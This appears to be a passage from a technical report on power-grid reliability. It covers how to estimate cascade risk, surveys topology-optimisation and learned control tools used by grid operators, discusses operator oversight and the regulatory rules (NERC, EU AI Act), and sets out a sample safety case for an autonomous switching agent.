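Importance sampling makes outages more common in the simulation than in reality, then corrects for this in the result. If a scenario has a true probability of $p$ and a probability of $q$ in the simulation, each run that ends in a cascade is given a weight of $p/q$. Suppose a cascade starts only if two particular lines fail in the same hour, and each does so independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A cascade then has a true probability of one in a million. If the simulation raises each line's probability to 1 in 10, both lines fail in about 100 out of 10,000 runs. Each of these runs has a weight of $(0.001/0.1)^2$, or 1 in 10,000, so their weights add up to about 0.01. Dividing by the 10,000 runs gives about one in a million, which matches the true probability. Ordinary sampling would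 need about 100 million runs to see as many cascades.

But the tester has to know which lines to choose. Raising the probability to 1 in 10 for all 186 lines of the 118-substation grid would put about 19 out of service in an average run, and the tester would learn little about realistic outages. The tester also has to know the true probabilities. If a single storm can bring down both lines, the real chance of losing them together might be 1 in 10,000, and the estimate would be 100 times too low.

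Splitting keeps the outage probabilities unchanged and concentrates on runs that are already going wrong. Suppose a large cascade develops in four stages, and a run has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each stage from the one before, for an overall probability of 1 in 10,000. The tester starts 1,000 runs, of which about 100 reach the first stage. The tester copies those 100 to make a new set of 1,000, which continue with different random events, and repeats the copying at the second and third stages. After about 4,000 partial runs, roughly 100 have become large cascades. Ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to produce that many.

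The copies can diverge only if something random happens after the split, such as a second outage or a change in the wind. The tester also needs a measure of how close a run is to disaster. If the tester used the obvious choice, line loading (ρ), the splitting method would discard runs heading for a high-voltage blackout like the Iberian one of 2025.

Adversarial search looks for failures directly, without estimating how often they occur. The 336 dangerous pairs in the 2014 comparison came from an earlier study that identified them as causes of large blackouts. The grid in that comparison has about 4.3 million possible pairs. A random sample of 1,200 pairs, the size used for the other tests, would have a 91% chance of missing all 336. The 2026 search for high-impact combinations of outages, described in the previous section, has a similar aim.

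A search that finds no failures proves little unless it covers every case, though any failure it does find gives engineers something definite to fix. The search also has to be repeated for each new policy, because the dangerous outages depend on how the controller has arranged the grid. Its results also depend on the simulator's accuracy. The average loss from the 336 pairs was about 3,000 MW in the DC program and nearly 24,000 MW in COSMIC.

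Learned cascade predictors replace the simulator with something faster. *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures* uses a limited number of simulated cascades to estimate how likely one component's failure is to cause another's. It then generates new cascades from these probabilities without solving flow equations. Running a detailed simulator a limited number of times and then switching to the interaction model takes less computing than running the detailed simulator for every cascade.

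A model trained on simulated cascades inherits the simulator's errors and may miss sequences absent from its training data. It is also poorly suited to a controller that changes the grid's topology, because splitting a substation changes which failures lead to which others. It is probably best used to choose cases for a slower simulator to check.

All these methods can reduce the number of runs by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but none corrects errors in the simulator itself. The number of runs was already manageable for simple models, so the methods help most with dynamic simulation, where each run takes a lot of computing time. Dai and colleagues found that their estimate of average loss on a 2,000-node grid was still rising after 2,000 random double outages.

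### When the controller changes the risk

A test measures the risk on a grid with particular flows and margins. If the controller does well, the grid operator has a reason to change both. Planners may allow larger transfers or build fewer lines, as RTE already does where automation can handle congestion. The grid then has less room for error than the one tested.

The corridor of three 400 MW lines from earlier sections is N-1 secure at 800 MW, so if one line fails, the other two can carry the flow whatever the controller does. A cascade requires a second line to fail before staff have reduced the flow. If the corridor has two line failures a year in total and staff take half an hour to reduce the flow, a second failure occurs in that time about once in 6,500 years.

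After a successful test at 800 MW, the grid operator allows 900 MW and relies on the controller to remove the extra 100 MW after an outage. Suppose the controller and the staff both fail to do this in time after one outage in 100. With two outages a year, the remaining lines would then overheat and disconnect about once in 50 years. The test at 800 MW could have run for centuries without revealing the problem, because the controller's failures did no harm at that level.

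The OPA model shows a similar effect over decades. Growing demand uses up spare capacity, blackouts prompt upgrades, and the grid stays close to its critical capacity. Measures that prevent small blackouts also reduce the pressure to upgrade. Carreras and colleagues warn that such measures can make large blackouts more likely, sometimes after a delay. A controller that clears minor overloads well could have this effect.

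Loading has a weaker effect in Nesti and colleagues' model. Heavier loading makes large blackouts somewhat more frequent but leaves the exponent unchanged, because city sizes determine the exponent. Cascades still became more complex in their simulations of the German grid. When they raised normal flow limits from 70% to 90% of the emergency limits, the share of blackouts in which the grid broke apart more than once rose from about 2% to 10%. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018) finds that the exponent does vary with the load on the grid in American records.

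Cotilla-Sanchez cites work with the DC program in which the risk of cascades was sometimes higher at lower demand, so testing only at the heaviest loading could miss the worst case. Testers would need to cover the full range of flows and margins that planners intend to allow once the controller is in service, and test again whenever planners extend that range.

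## Learned and automated tools in control rooms

Grid operators already use software to choose topologies and activate reserves, but most of it only makes recommendations to people, and little of it uses machine learning. The table lists six systems, from least to most autonomous.

| System | What it does | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFlow, TenneT | Calculates whether the grid is secure | Conventional calculation | In service since March 2026 |
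| GridOptions, TenneT | Recommends topologies for the next day | Full calculation, then optimisation | In a control room, at an early stage |
| ToOp, Elia Group | Recommends topologies | Genetic search | On trial with planners at two grid operators |
| Jiangsu prototype, China | Chooses settings to control voltage and losses | Reinforcement learning | Installed around 2020, present use unclear |
| Xinchang pilot, China | Stops hydropower units and reconfigures local lines | Reinforcement learning | Pilot, June 2026 |
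| Optimizer Autopilot, Swissgrid | Activates balancing energy | Forecast, then cheapest offers | In service since 2025 |

Software that only calculates can enter service quickly. LF Energy (2026), a foundation for open-source energy software, reports that the Dutch grid operator TenneT took five months from project start to ReFlow's first production release. TenneT already had a suitable computing platform, and the developers worked alongside the people who run the grid.

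### GridOptions

TenneT built GridOptions for a congested part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. The program doesn't learn, though some people at TenneT call it an AI tool. According to *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, it covers nine substations, opens at most three couplers at once and keeps at least two lines on every busbar. These restrictions leave few enough topologies to calculate the DC flows for each one at every time step of the next day, with the grid intact and after each outage. The program then favours topologies that stay within limits for many hours in a row.

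The next step is to combine these topologies into schedules for the whole day. Suppose the day has three periods, and the grid starts in topology A, with every coupler closed. Topology B has one substation split. The table shows the highest line loading after any single outage.

| | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology A | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Topology B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

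Topology A fails the N-1 check at midday, so every acceptable schedule uses B then. Suppose each schedule is scored by the sum of its three loadings plus a weight $w$ for each change of topology, with lower scores being better. Using B all day scores $2.72 + w$. Using B through midday and A in the evening scores $2.65 + 2w$, which is lower only if $w$ is below 0.07. The second schedule has the lower total loading, but an operator who dislikes switching would choose the first.

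GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random and finds the schedules that score best under each set. It narrows these to 20 or 30 that differ in which substations they use, then checks them with an AC calculation in the commercial software that TenneT's operators already use. The operator compares the results on a dashboard and chooses one. According to Viebahn and colleagues, simple schedules often cut the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. On one day, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one time step.

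In TenneT's first deployment, the software tests only a fixed shortlist of schedules against each day's new forecast. Running the full search every day could keep operators waiting too long, and it would give them too many unfamiliar schedules to understand before they could use them. The full search runs separately on historical days, and TenneT can revise the shortlist about once a month after going through new schedules with the operators.

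For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators over two half-shifts in a TenneT control room that had the GridOptions tool. The operators compared the tool's suggestions with their own judgement. Koster describes GridOptions as still in an early stage of development.

### ToOp

Elia Group's ToOp covers much larger grids, where calculating every combination of substation changes and line disconnections is impossible. On one of its two test grids, there are about 10¹⁹ ways to choose three substation changes and two line disconnections. ToOp uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate topologies and combines pairs of them. It keeps the best candidate in each of 552 categories, defined by how many substations a candidate splits, how many lines it disconnects and how many elements it moves between busbars. Planners can therefore choose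 between simple and complicated remedies.

Of the 15 minutes, loading the grid model takes seven, the search takes three and the AC checks take five. During the search, Westerbeck and colleagues evaluated 768,064 topologies on one grid and 512,128 on the other.

Westerbeck and colleagues measured congestion by adding up each line's worst overload after any single outage. The best topologies reduced the total from 1,269 to 160 MW on the first grid and from 2,637 to 905 MW on the second. But each figure is for a single moment on one historical day, and they say that other moments give very different results.

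On the second grid, only 16.9% of the candidates that looked good in the DC calculation passed the AC check, so most recommendations from a tool without that check would have been bad. About a quarter of the candidates failed because the AC flows showed no improvement or more overloaded lines. Many others failed because the AC equations had no solution, and the researchers suspect voltage collapse explains a good share of those.

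Westerbeck and Mitri (2026) scheduled a September demonstration of ToOp combined with an RTE program for redispatch and phase-shifting transformers. They say the combination can work in real time, but a demonstration still falls short of control-room use.

### How common such tools are

*Network Topology Optimisation*, a December 2025 review by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), counts 13 grid operators with topology tools that are at least partly developed and operational. The review team interviewed nine operators and six vendors and used published material for the rest, so it did not inspect all 13 tools.

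NESO concludes in its review that current tools are still in test environments or give control rooms only limited support. Typically, a support team runs the software and passes the results to the operators. No tool automatically handles thermal, voltage and stability limits together, and only a few operators have begun to use machine learning.

NESO's review credits the most automated product with "automated execution for 95%" of topology actions, but doesn't explain whether "execution" means running the calculations or operating the switches. Calculation seems more likely, because NESO also found that vendors and grid operators have not fully integrated these tools with the systems that control equipment.

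The financial evidence is promising but limited. NESO reports that one tool in North America has saved $100 million in congestion costs, but doesn't say over what period. For Britain, it estimates that considering two or three switching actions together could save a further 1% to 3% of balancing costs, which it puts at £75 million a year. That figure is 3% of the £2.5 billion spent in 2023/24, and a 1% saving would be £25 million.

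At NESO, choosing a topology is still "a wholly manual process". The review proposes a first tool by March 2028 that covers only thermal overloads and DC flows, and a complete one by April 2036.

German grid operators have tested reinforcement learning against mathematical optimisation. Lichtinghagen, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *InnOpTEM*, report on a three-year project that developed four ways to combine switching with redispatch. One used several reinforcement-learning agents, and the other three used mathematical optimisation, one of them with rules that select topologies beforehand. The team ran all four on historical data in a simulation at the grid operator Amprion. The results suggest that switching could reduce redispatch, and the team considers several of the methods suitable in principle. The team also thinks practical use depends most on how many real constraints a method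 includes. That counts against choosing a learned method only for its speed.

The U.S. Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Control rooms may not use any of these tools for years.

Researchers have also proposed assistants that operators could question. Viebahn and colleagues want one that exchanges information with operators in both directions and puts their decision tools in one place. Koster designed interfaces with a similar aim, because operators now spend a lot of time comparing separate screens. A language model could handle the conversation, but neither work reports one in use.

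A language model can also state a wrong line loading as fluently as a right one. Having it request every number from the grid operator's power-flow software would prevent invented figures, but the model could still misunderstand the question and test the wrong coupler. The number would then be correct for an action the operator had not asked about, so the display would need to show which switches the software had changed.

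### Learned controllers in China

The best-known learned system in a transmission control centre is a prototype at the Jiangsu provincial power company. It reads the state of the grid every five minutes and responds in under 20 milliseconds, according to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*. It regulates voltage and reduces transmission losses while respecting thermal limits, but relieving overloaded lines is not its main purpose.

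A later paper, *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), describes tests of line-flow control at an unnamed provincial control centre in East China. The learning method and five-minute interval match those of the Jiangsu system, so this may well be the same system. The agent changes generator output and does not switch lines.

The researchers collected 51,891 recorded grid states from January to July 2020, trained the agent on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest. The agent had to keep five transmission corridors below 90% of their limits by adjusting 150 generators. It did so within three rounds of adjustment and changed generator output by no more than 5%. A second version cleared every overload on the province's lines of 200 kilovolts and above within four rounds.

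These results are better than any the competition agents achieved, but the task is easier in some ways. Generator output can be adjusted a little at a time, and each recorded state is a separate problem, so an early mistake cannot affect the rest of a month. The states are also only five minutes apart, so if the researchers divided them at random, most test cases had a near-copy in the training set.

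The constraints also leave out outages. Limits on a corridor often already allow for the loss of one line, but limits on individual lines usually don't. The second version could therefore clear every overload and still leave a grid that fails the N-1 criterion.

The design uses an AC power-flow calculation to check each of the agent's proposals before anyone carries it out. The researchers ran their tests in the control centre, but the published results come from calculations on recorded states and include no months-long record of the agent running real generators. The data are also more than six years old. The work shows that a learned controller can run on a control centre's live data, but not that one is in routine use today.

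The researchers recommend updating the agent's training every day. This keeps the agent up to date with the grid, but each update also changes an agent that operators may have learned to trust.

A pilot project in Zhejiang province comes closer to having a learned agent switch lines. On 12 June 2026, high solar output in Xinchang County pushed power backwards through the local grid. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that an agent trained by reinforcement learning ordered hydropower units to stop and automatically changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, after which the reverse flow ended.

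Xinhua, China's state news agency, does not say whether a person confirmed the commands or how often the agent has acted wrongly. The lines are distribution lines, which supply local customers, so a mistake could cut off part of a county but is much less likely to start a cascade across a region.

### Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot

The Swiss grid operator's Optimizer Autopilot is the clearest case of a tool that acts without prior approval. When production or consumption differs from the schedule, the operator corrects the difference with balancing energy, which it calls control energy. Power plants and other providers offer to raise or lower their output at a price. The Autopilot forecasts how much balancing energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them.

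Swissgrid calls the whole tool artificial intelligence but does not name its methods. Choosing the cheapest offers needs only ordinary optimisation, so any learning is probably in the forecast. RTE's NAZA controllers also act without approval, but they rely on a written model of the grid and do not learn.

At first the tool only gave advice, and staff hardly used it. Some doubted that a machine could do better than people with decades of experience, and using it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help run it in the control centre. The teams involved then decided at a joint meeting to try it properly. They made the tool automatic and put it into service between January and May 2025. Operators still check the results regularly, but they do so after the energy has been activated. Swissgrid says the tool lowers costs but gives no figures for savings or errors.

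An error in balancing is usually easy to correct and does limited harm, roughly in proportion to its size. In continental Europe, shared automatic reserves supply 3,000 MW when the frequency is 0.2 hertz too low, and reduce output by the same amount when it is 0.2 hertz too high. If the Autopilot activates 150 MW too much, the frequency rises by about 0.01 hertz. Swissgrid's measurements show the imbalance almost at once, and other reserves can correct it within minutes.

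A small switching error can have severe consequences. When E.ON's staff closed a coupler in 2006, a small rise in current tripped a relay, and reopening the coupler would not have reversed the cascade that followed. Switching can also leave the grid vulnerable to the next outage while every measurement looks normal, so staff may not know they need to correct anything.

This difference makes balancing a good place to start automating, though automated balancing has its own risks. Balancing energy has to travel over lines, so activating the cheapest plant could overload a line that is already close to its limit. Operators that use the same software could also make the same error at once. If 20 grid operators used the same forecast and each activated 150 MW too much at the same moment, they would use up the whole 3,000 MW reserve. One safe year at Swissgrid would provide little evidence about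 that case, and even less about a controller that switches lines.

### What people still check

Planners using ToOp make the final decision but have little time for it. A 15-minute search leaves them about 30 minutes in Germany, where the topology step takes 45, and less than 15 in Belgium, where operators aim to finish in under 30. Planners would need that time to understand the proposal and run any studies the program left out, including short-circuit currents and dynamic stability. The InnOpTEM team adds two more checks for operators, covering the failure of a busbar and power that shifts onto lower-voltage grids.

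In the test on the second grid, 133 topologies passed ToOp's AC check. A planner who divided 30 minutes equally among them would have under 14 seconds for each. The planner will look closely at only a few, so how the program sorts its results partly determines which one the planner chooses.

Human judgement helps in choosing between topologies. The topology with the lowest total overload on that grid, 905 MW, disconnected two lines and split two substations. Another disconnected two lines, split no substations and left an overload of 918 MW. A program that minimised only the overload would choose the first, but Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the second because the 13 MW difference is about the size of a typical forecast error and each extra switching action adds risk.

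Researchers at Elia Group and TenneT have tried to write down such preferences. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026), they showed operators proposed topologies and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into constraints for the software, including avoiding new congestion, limiting the number of switching actions, keeping voltages and voltage angles within safe limits, and coordinating with neighbouring grids.

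This takes little effort and can reveal what a simulator has missed, but it only collects objections that an operator thinks of. The staff at Landesbergen in 2006 would have approved their own switching action, because they expected it to lower the current. Objections based on experience are likely to catch different mistakes from calculations of relay behaviour, such as those in ToOp's optional cascade module.

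### Over-reliance

People who supervise a reliable tool may stop checking it. Koster saw little sign of this at TenneT, where operators repeatedly compared forecasts with live measurements and tested their own ideas in contingency studies before acting. They did this partly because they bear responsibility for the decision, and perhaps also because the forecasts were often out of date or wrong, so they had learned to doubt them. With a tool that is right 99 times out of 100, operators would see fewer errors to remind them to check.

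During a congestion event, the operators Koster watched concentrated on solving the immediate problem, and some looked only at the display of line loadings until their workload eased. Operators may therefore check a recommendation least carefully in an emergency, when a mistake would do the most harm.

Observing operators, or recording how often they accept good recommendations, is not enough to determine how often they would catch a bad one. Suppose 2% of a tool's recommendations are unsafe and a planner accepts 99% of all its recommendations. Even if every recommendation the planner rejects is unsafe, the planner catches only half of the unsafe ones.

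A grid operator could measure how often its control-room staff catch a tool's errors by planting wrong recommendations among ordinary ones in a training simulator, without telling staff which are wrong. The test would need a fair number of planted errors to give a precise rate. If staff caught 18 of 20, the measured rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The test should also include busy periods, when people are most likely to accept an answer without checking it.

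### Explanations and readable rules

An explanation might help operators decide when to disagree with a tool. One approach is to replace a neural network with rules that a person can read. For example, Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a decision tree to imitate a PPO agent on the 14-substation grid.

The tree is better understood as a new controller than as an explanation of the neural-network agent. It picked the agent's highest-rated action in 78% of test states. The agent relied mainly on line loadings, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. An operator who read the tree to find out why the agent had acted would often get the wrong reason.

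If the tree itself runs the grid, its rules are the ones that determine the actions taken, but they are very coarse. One leaf covers nearly 90% of the recorded cases and always chooses to rearrange substation 8. An engineer can easily see what the tree will do, but cannot tell from the rule which line the action relieves or what would happen after an outage. The rules may be coarse partly because the researchers recorded only states with some line above ρ = 0.85, so the tree could fit them without learning much about when a grid is stressed.

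Still, an engineer can test a rule like this. Because one action accounts for most of the policy, a protection department could study that action thoroughly, including its effect on relays and short-circuit currents. This would be much harder with a neural network that spreads its choices over thousands of actions. On a large grid, though, the tree would probably no longer be readable. Even with 14 substations, some paths through it contain 18 tests. Dmitruka and Freivalds also did not ask operators whether the rules helped them spot mistakes.

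An operator reviewing a single proposal may find a comparison with the default more useful than the policy's internal reasoning. GridOptions shows the hourly loading for each schedule alongside the default of leaving every coupler closed. The operator can see what difference the schedule would make, and look up the outage that causes the highest loading, without knowing how the program found the schedule.

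### When approval is a real check

One event during Koster's visit shows what a person can contribute. The loading on a connection rose to 110%, though the forecast had shown no congestion. TenneT's operators sometimes accept 100% to 120% of N-1 capacity for a while, so the senior operator watched and prepared a backup. When the loading reached 120%, he tested two switching options in contingency studies, but neither was good enough. He then isolated part of the grid, which removed the overload but left that part without N-1 security. He ordered redispatch as a lasting solution. He later found that a plant that had declared zero production was generating 70 MW, which had caused the overload.

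A tool that used the declared schedule would have left out those 70 MW. Its search and its AC check would both have used the wrong flows, because both start from the same forecast. An operator who approved the result after reading only the tool's report would not have checked it independently. This operator found the error because he compared the forecast with live measurements, which did not depend on it.

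A reviewer can therefore catch errors in the data only if they have another source of information, and errors in the reasoning only if they have time to work through the proposed action or have studied it before. They also need a safe alternative if they reject the action. If the only alternative is an overload that will trip a line in four minutes, most reviewers will approve whatever the tool proposes.

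Day-ahead planning can meet these conditions. Planners have some time to check a proposed topology with other tools, and they can use redispatch instead if they reject it. They also need to keep choosing topologies by hand occasionally, because people who no longer practise the task will find it harder to judge the software's answers.

An agent that acts every five minutes leaves the operator much less time to review each proposal. The operator would have to notice the proposal, understand it, run a contingency study and decide, while also handling whatever caused the problem. An agent that asks for help only when it expects to fail, as in the 2021 alarm competition, may hand over control with even less time left. If approval takes one click and operators almost never refuse, the approval step mainly determines who is blamed when an action goes wrong.

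TenneT's fixed shortlist suggests a better way to make fast decisions. Operators examine each schedule when nothing is urgent, so on the day they only have to recognise it and decide whether it suits the conditions. A learned agent could likewise choose within seconds from topologies that people had studied over weeks. Their review would not cover when the agent acts or which topology it chooses, and a topology that is safe on a winter evening may be unsafe on a summer afternoon. Each topology would therefore need a stated range of flows, voltages and equipment in service, and separate software could check that grid conditions were within that range before the agent used it.

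## Who must approve an autonomous controller, and on what evidence

Neither the North American reliability rules nor European grid law contains a procedure written for learned controllers. A grid operator that wanted an agent to switch busbars on its own would have to work within rules meant for people and relays and, in Europe, a general law on artificial intelligence.

### Who answers for the grid today

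NERC's rules bind the companies that run the grid, not the vendors that sell them software. Standard TOP-001 requires a transmission company to keep its area reliable, by acting itself or giving orders to others. The company must assess the grid at least every 30 minutes and start a prepared plan when it finds that a limit has been exceeded. The strictest limits are those whose violation could cause instability or a cascade across a wide area. Each has a maximum time, 30 minutes or less, for which it may be exceeded. A company that stays over the limit for longer breaks the rule, even if software made the mistake.

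Standard PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. A program cannot hold one, but the standard does not require a certified person to make every switching decision. Automatic schemes already switch without a certified person.

These rules therefore do not forbid a learned controller, but they were not written for one. The closest category is the remedial action scheme, which NERC defines as a scheme that detects predetermined conditions and automatically takes corrective action, which can include reconfiguring the grid. An agent that activates at ρ = 0.95 and splits a substation seems to fit this definition, and it would then need the outside review described earlier. Its owner could argue that a neural network responds to patterns nobody determined in advance, but that would be a poor reason for less scrutiny.

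The definition excludes automatic sequences that a human operator starts by hand. A tool that requires an operator's click may therefore get no review from outside the company, even if the operator always clicks "yes".

The European Union's 2017 regulation on system operation also makes each grid operator responsible for its own network. The operator must prepare and activate remedial actions, which can include topology changes, and coordinate those that affect its neighbours. It must also certify its control-room staff before they may work unsupervised. If it uses a special protection scheme, it must evaluate what would happen if the scheme malfunctioned, and verify that the scheme is about as reliable as the primary relays. An operator could probably evaluate the effects of a malfunction in a learned policy that had few actions, but nobody has shown how to verify that such a policy is reliable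 enough.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a topology optimiser

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems already in service before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

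A grid operator could therefore put an agent into service in November 2027 and avoid the duties until it redesigned the agent. The amendments do not settle whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

They do change the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

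The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, interpret the electricity category narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the company using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

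There is a good case that a topology optimiser falls outside the definition. Grid operators want one mainly to reduce redispatch costs, and relays protect the conductors whether or not the optimiser works. The draft guidelines exclude a system that optimises the grid by forecasting demand while other equipment handles the core safety functions. The developer also has some control over the classification, because the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves it to the provider to determine the system's intended purpose.

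But a thermal limit exists partly to keep a hot line from sagging into whatever is below it, so an agent that clears overloads does protect people and property. The draft guidelines classify software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in order to monitor load distribution or grid stability, so it would be strange to exempt an agent that opens a breaker in response to an overload. The exception for dangerous failures also applies regardless of the developer's stated purpose. DLA Piper, another law firm, contrasts an energy optimiser whose failure only reduces efficiency with AI that detects overheating and triggers a shutdown. A switching agent resembles the optimiser in normal operation, but a bad switching action can black out a region.

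The disagreement is over whether harm caused by a blackout counts. If it does, an autonomous switching agent clearly qualifies, because a malfunction could cut power to hospitals and traffic lights. The agent is less likely to qualify if a malfunction must directly damage equipment or injure someone, since relays usually prevent that. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page supports counting blackout harm, since it justifies the category by the risk to lives and the disruption of social and economic activities.

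An agent that clears overloads without approval is therefore probably high-risk, but a day-ahead planning tool that recommends cheaper topologies probably is not. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines treat a system's intended purpose as decisive and do not exempt it just because a person is involved.

High-risk status under the AI Act brings duties on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight and robustness. But the Act lets providers of critical-infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, so a grid operator that built its own agent would be approving its own work. North American remedial action schemes get a more independent review, although the rules for them do not mention AI.

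### Guidance and audits

A NERC white paper on machine learning in real-time operation treats the technology mainly as support for operators. As a white paper, it creates no requirements.

In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. They advise companies to use AI there only where the benefit justifies the risk, to keep people responsible for safety decisions, and to build in a fallback for when the AI fails. They warn especially against letting large language models make safety decisions. A switching agent that picks from a fixed list is a much simpler program, but the advice on oversight and fallback applies equally to it. The guidance doesn't specify a sufficient error rate or test length, so a company could follow all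 of it and still not know whether its controller was ready.

New York's regulators have started by auditing how utilities use AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reports that the audit began on 17 September. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days to list every use of AI and disclose their policies for it, which the regulators will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The order's definition of AI includes software that only makes recommendations. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year and state what kind of model they use.

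The uses named so far include inspections, outage prediction and customer service, but not switching transmission lines. A regulator would learn from an inventory that a controller exists, but not whether it is safe. The S Line scheme was also on record before the 2011 blackout, but no one reviewed it periodically.

Records are another weak point. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A utility can fairly easily fix part of this for a switching agent by storing the inputs, the exact version of the model and any random numbers the agent used. Engineers can then replay a decision and get the same answer. The replay shows what the agent did, but not why the neural network preferred one action to another.

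### Model updates that bypass change control

Power companies have strict procedures for changing software that affects the grid. NERC's standard CIP-010 requires them to record a baseline for important computer systems and to authorise changes to it. The baseline typically covers the operating system, installed programs, open network ports and security patches.

A model can change without altering anything on that list. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes how a vendor's model update can change the recommendation an operator sees without the utility's change process detecting it. The same can happen when a vendor activates an extra function in software that passed the utility's review long before, or when staff link an approved tool to another source of data. Some of these tools affect how people run the grid but fall outside NERC's cybersecurity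 rules.

The company can close part of this gap by treating the neural network's parameters as controlled software. It stores a digital fingerprint of the approved file, and the agent does not start if the file it loads has a different fingerprint. This is harder when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because the company cannot inspect the file. That seems reason enough to insist on a local copy for a controller with switching authority.

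Before approving an update, engineers can replay recorded grid states through the old and new versions of the controller. If their actions differ in 600 of 50,000 states, the engineers can study those 600. Replay will miss differences that appear only in conditions absent from the records, and those conditions are often the important ones.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. If the company replaces static line ratings with dynamic ones, every ρ shifts, so the agent acts at different moments and from different states. The threshold tests described earlier showed that a shift of this kind can make an agent fail much more often. Change control therefore has to cover the ratings, the grid model and the measurements that feed the agent, as well as the agent itself.

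### A safety case for one region

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear and offshore oil regulators require safety cases. The following case is for an invented but realistic proposal.

A region has 12 substations at 110 kilovolts. At six of them, engineers have assigned every line, generator and load permanently to one of two busbars, so the agent can switch only the coupler between the busbars. It may open or close one coupler at a time and have at most two open at once. That allows 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 topologies. Thirty-six pairs of topologies differ by one coupler, and the agent can move either way between them, which makes 72 possible moves.

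| Claim | Evidence | Can present methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can operate only these couplers, and only within the limit of two | An interlock separate from the agent, tested for every move | Yes |
| Relays, breakers and couplers can cope with all 22 topologies | Short-circuit and relay studies | Yes, until the grid changes |
| No wrong move starts a cascade | Simulation of every move in stressed conditions | Mostly, because cascade simulators disagree |
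| Each approved move leaves the region N-1 secure for the next hour | A full AC check of every outage | Yes, if the data and forecast are right |
| The data match the real grid | Comparison with separate measurements | Partly |
| Staff can take over when the agent stops | Drills, and redispatch held in reserve | Partly |
| The agent lowers costs | A year or more of trials | Yes |
| Large blackouts do not become more frequent | Decades of operation | No |

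Most of this is possible because there are so few topologies. Steady line flows depend only on the final topology, not on the order of the moves that led to it, so engineers who test all 22 topologies have covered every sequence the agent could produce. They still have to simulate the moment of switching, which means 36,000 cases for 500 stressed grid states and 72 moves. Dai and colleagues needed roughly 53 seconds per case on a 200-node grid. At that rate, one computer would take about 22 days and 50 computers about half a day.

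If a topology fails in some of those states, the engineers either remove it or allow it only in conditions where it passed. Each condition becomes part of the safety case, because someone has to make sure the software recognises it correctly.

The check before each move also takes little computing time. With 120 outages to consider and 10 milliseconds per calculation, testing all 22 topologies takes 27 seconds on one processor. Testing them at every five-minute step of the next hour takes about five minutes, or half a minute on ten processors.

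At that speed, an exhaustive search could choose the topology itself, and the region would not need a learned agent. To be worth using, a learned policy would have to plan better across the day or handle regions with too many topologies to search. In those larger regions, a learned controller would be more useful but harder to approve, because engineers could no longer test every topology and much of the argument above would fail.

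The agent may act only inside stated operating limits. In this case, at most one line in the region may be out of service, voltages must be between 95% and 105% of nominal, and consumption and wind output must lie within the range the engineers studied. The upper voltage limit is there because of cases like the Iberian blackout. The grid model must also have matched measurements within the past five minutes. The agent may make at most one move every 15 minutes and six a day, and none while staff are switching nearby.

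Outside these limits the agent stops, leaves the couplers as they are and alerts the control room. Leaving them is a reasonable fallback because the last check showed the region to be N-1 secure for the next hour. Closing every coupler would be riskier, since it could raise fault currents or overload a line. The grid operator also keeps enough redispatch available to restore security without the agent. This reduces the savings, but without it the staff would lack the means to restore security when they took over.

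The claim about data is the weakest of those that protect the grid hour by hour. One useful test is to compare each move's predicted effect with the measured one. If the model predicts that a move will take 40 MW off a line and the measured drop is 28 MW, the model contains an error, and the interlock should block further moves until someone finds it. The test works only after the first bad move, so the simulations of wrong moves matter a great deal. The test also cannot detect a line rating that is too high.

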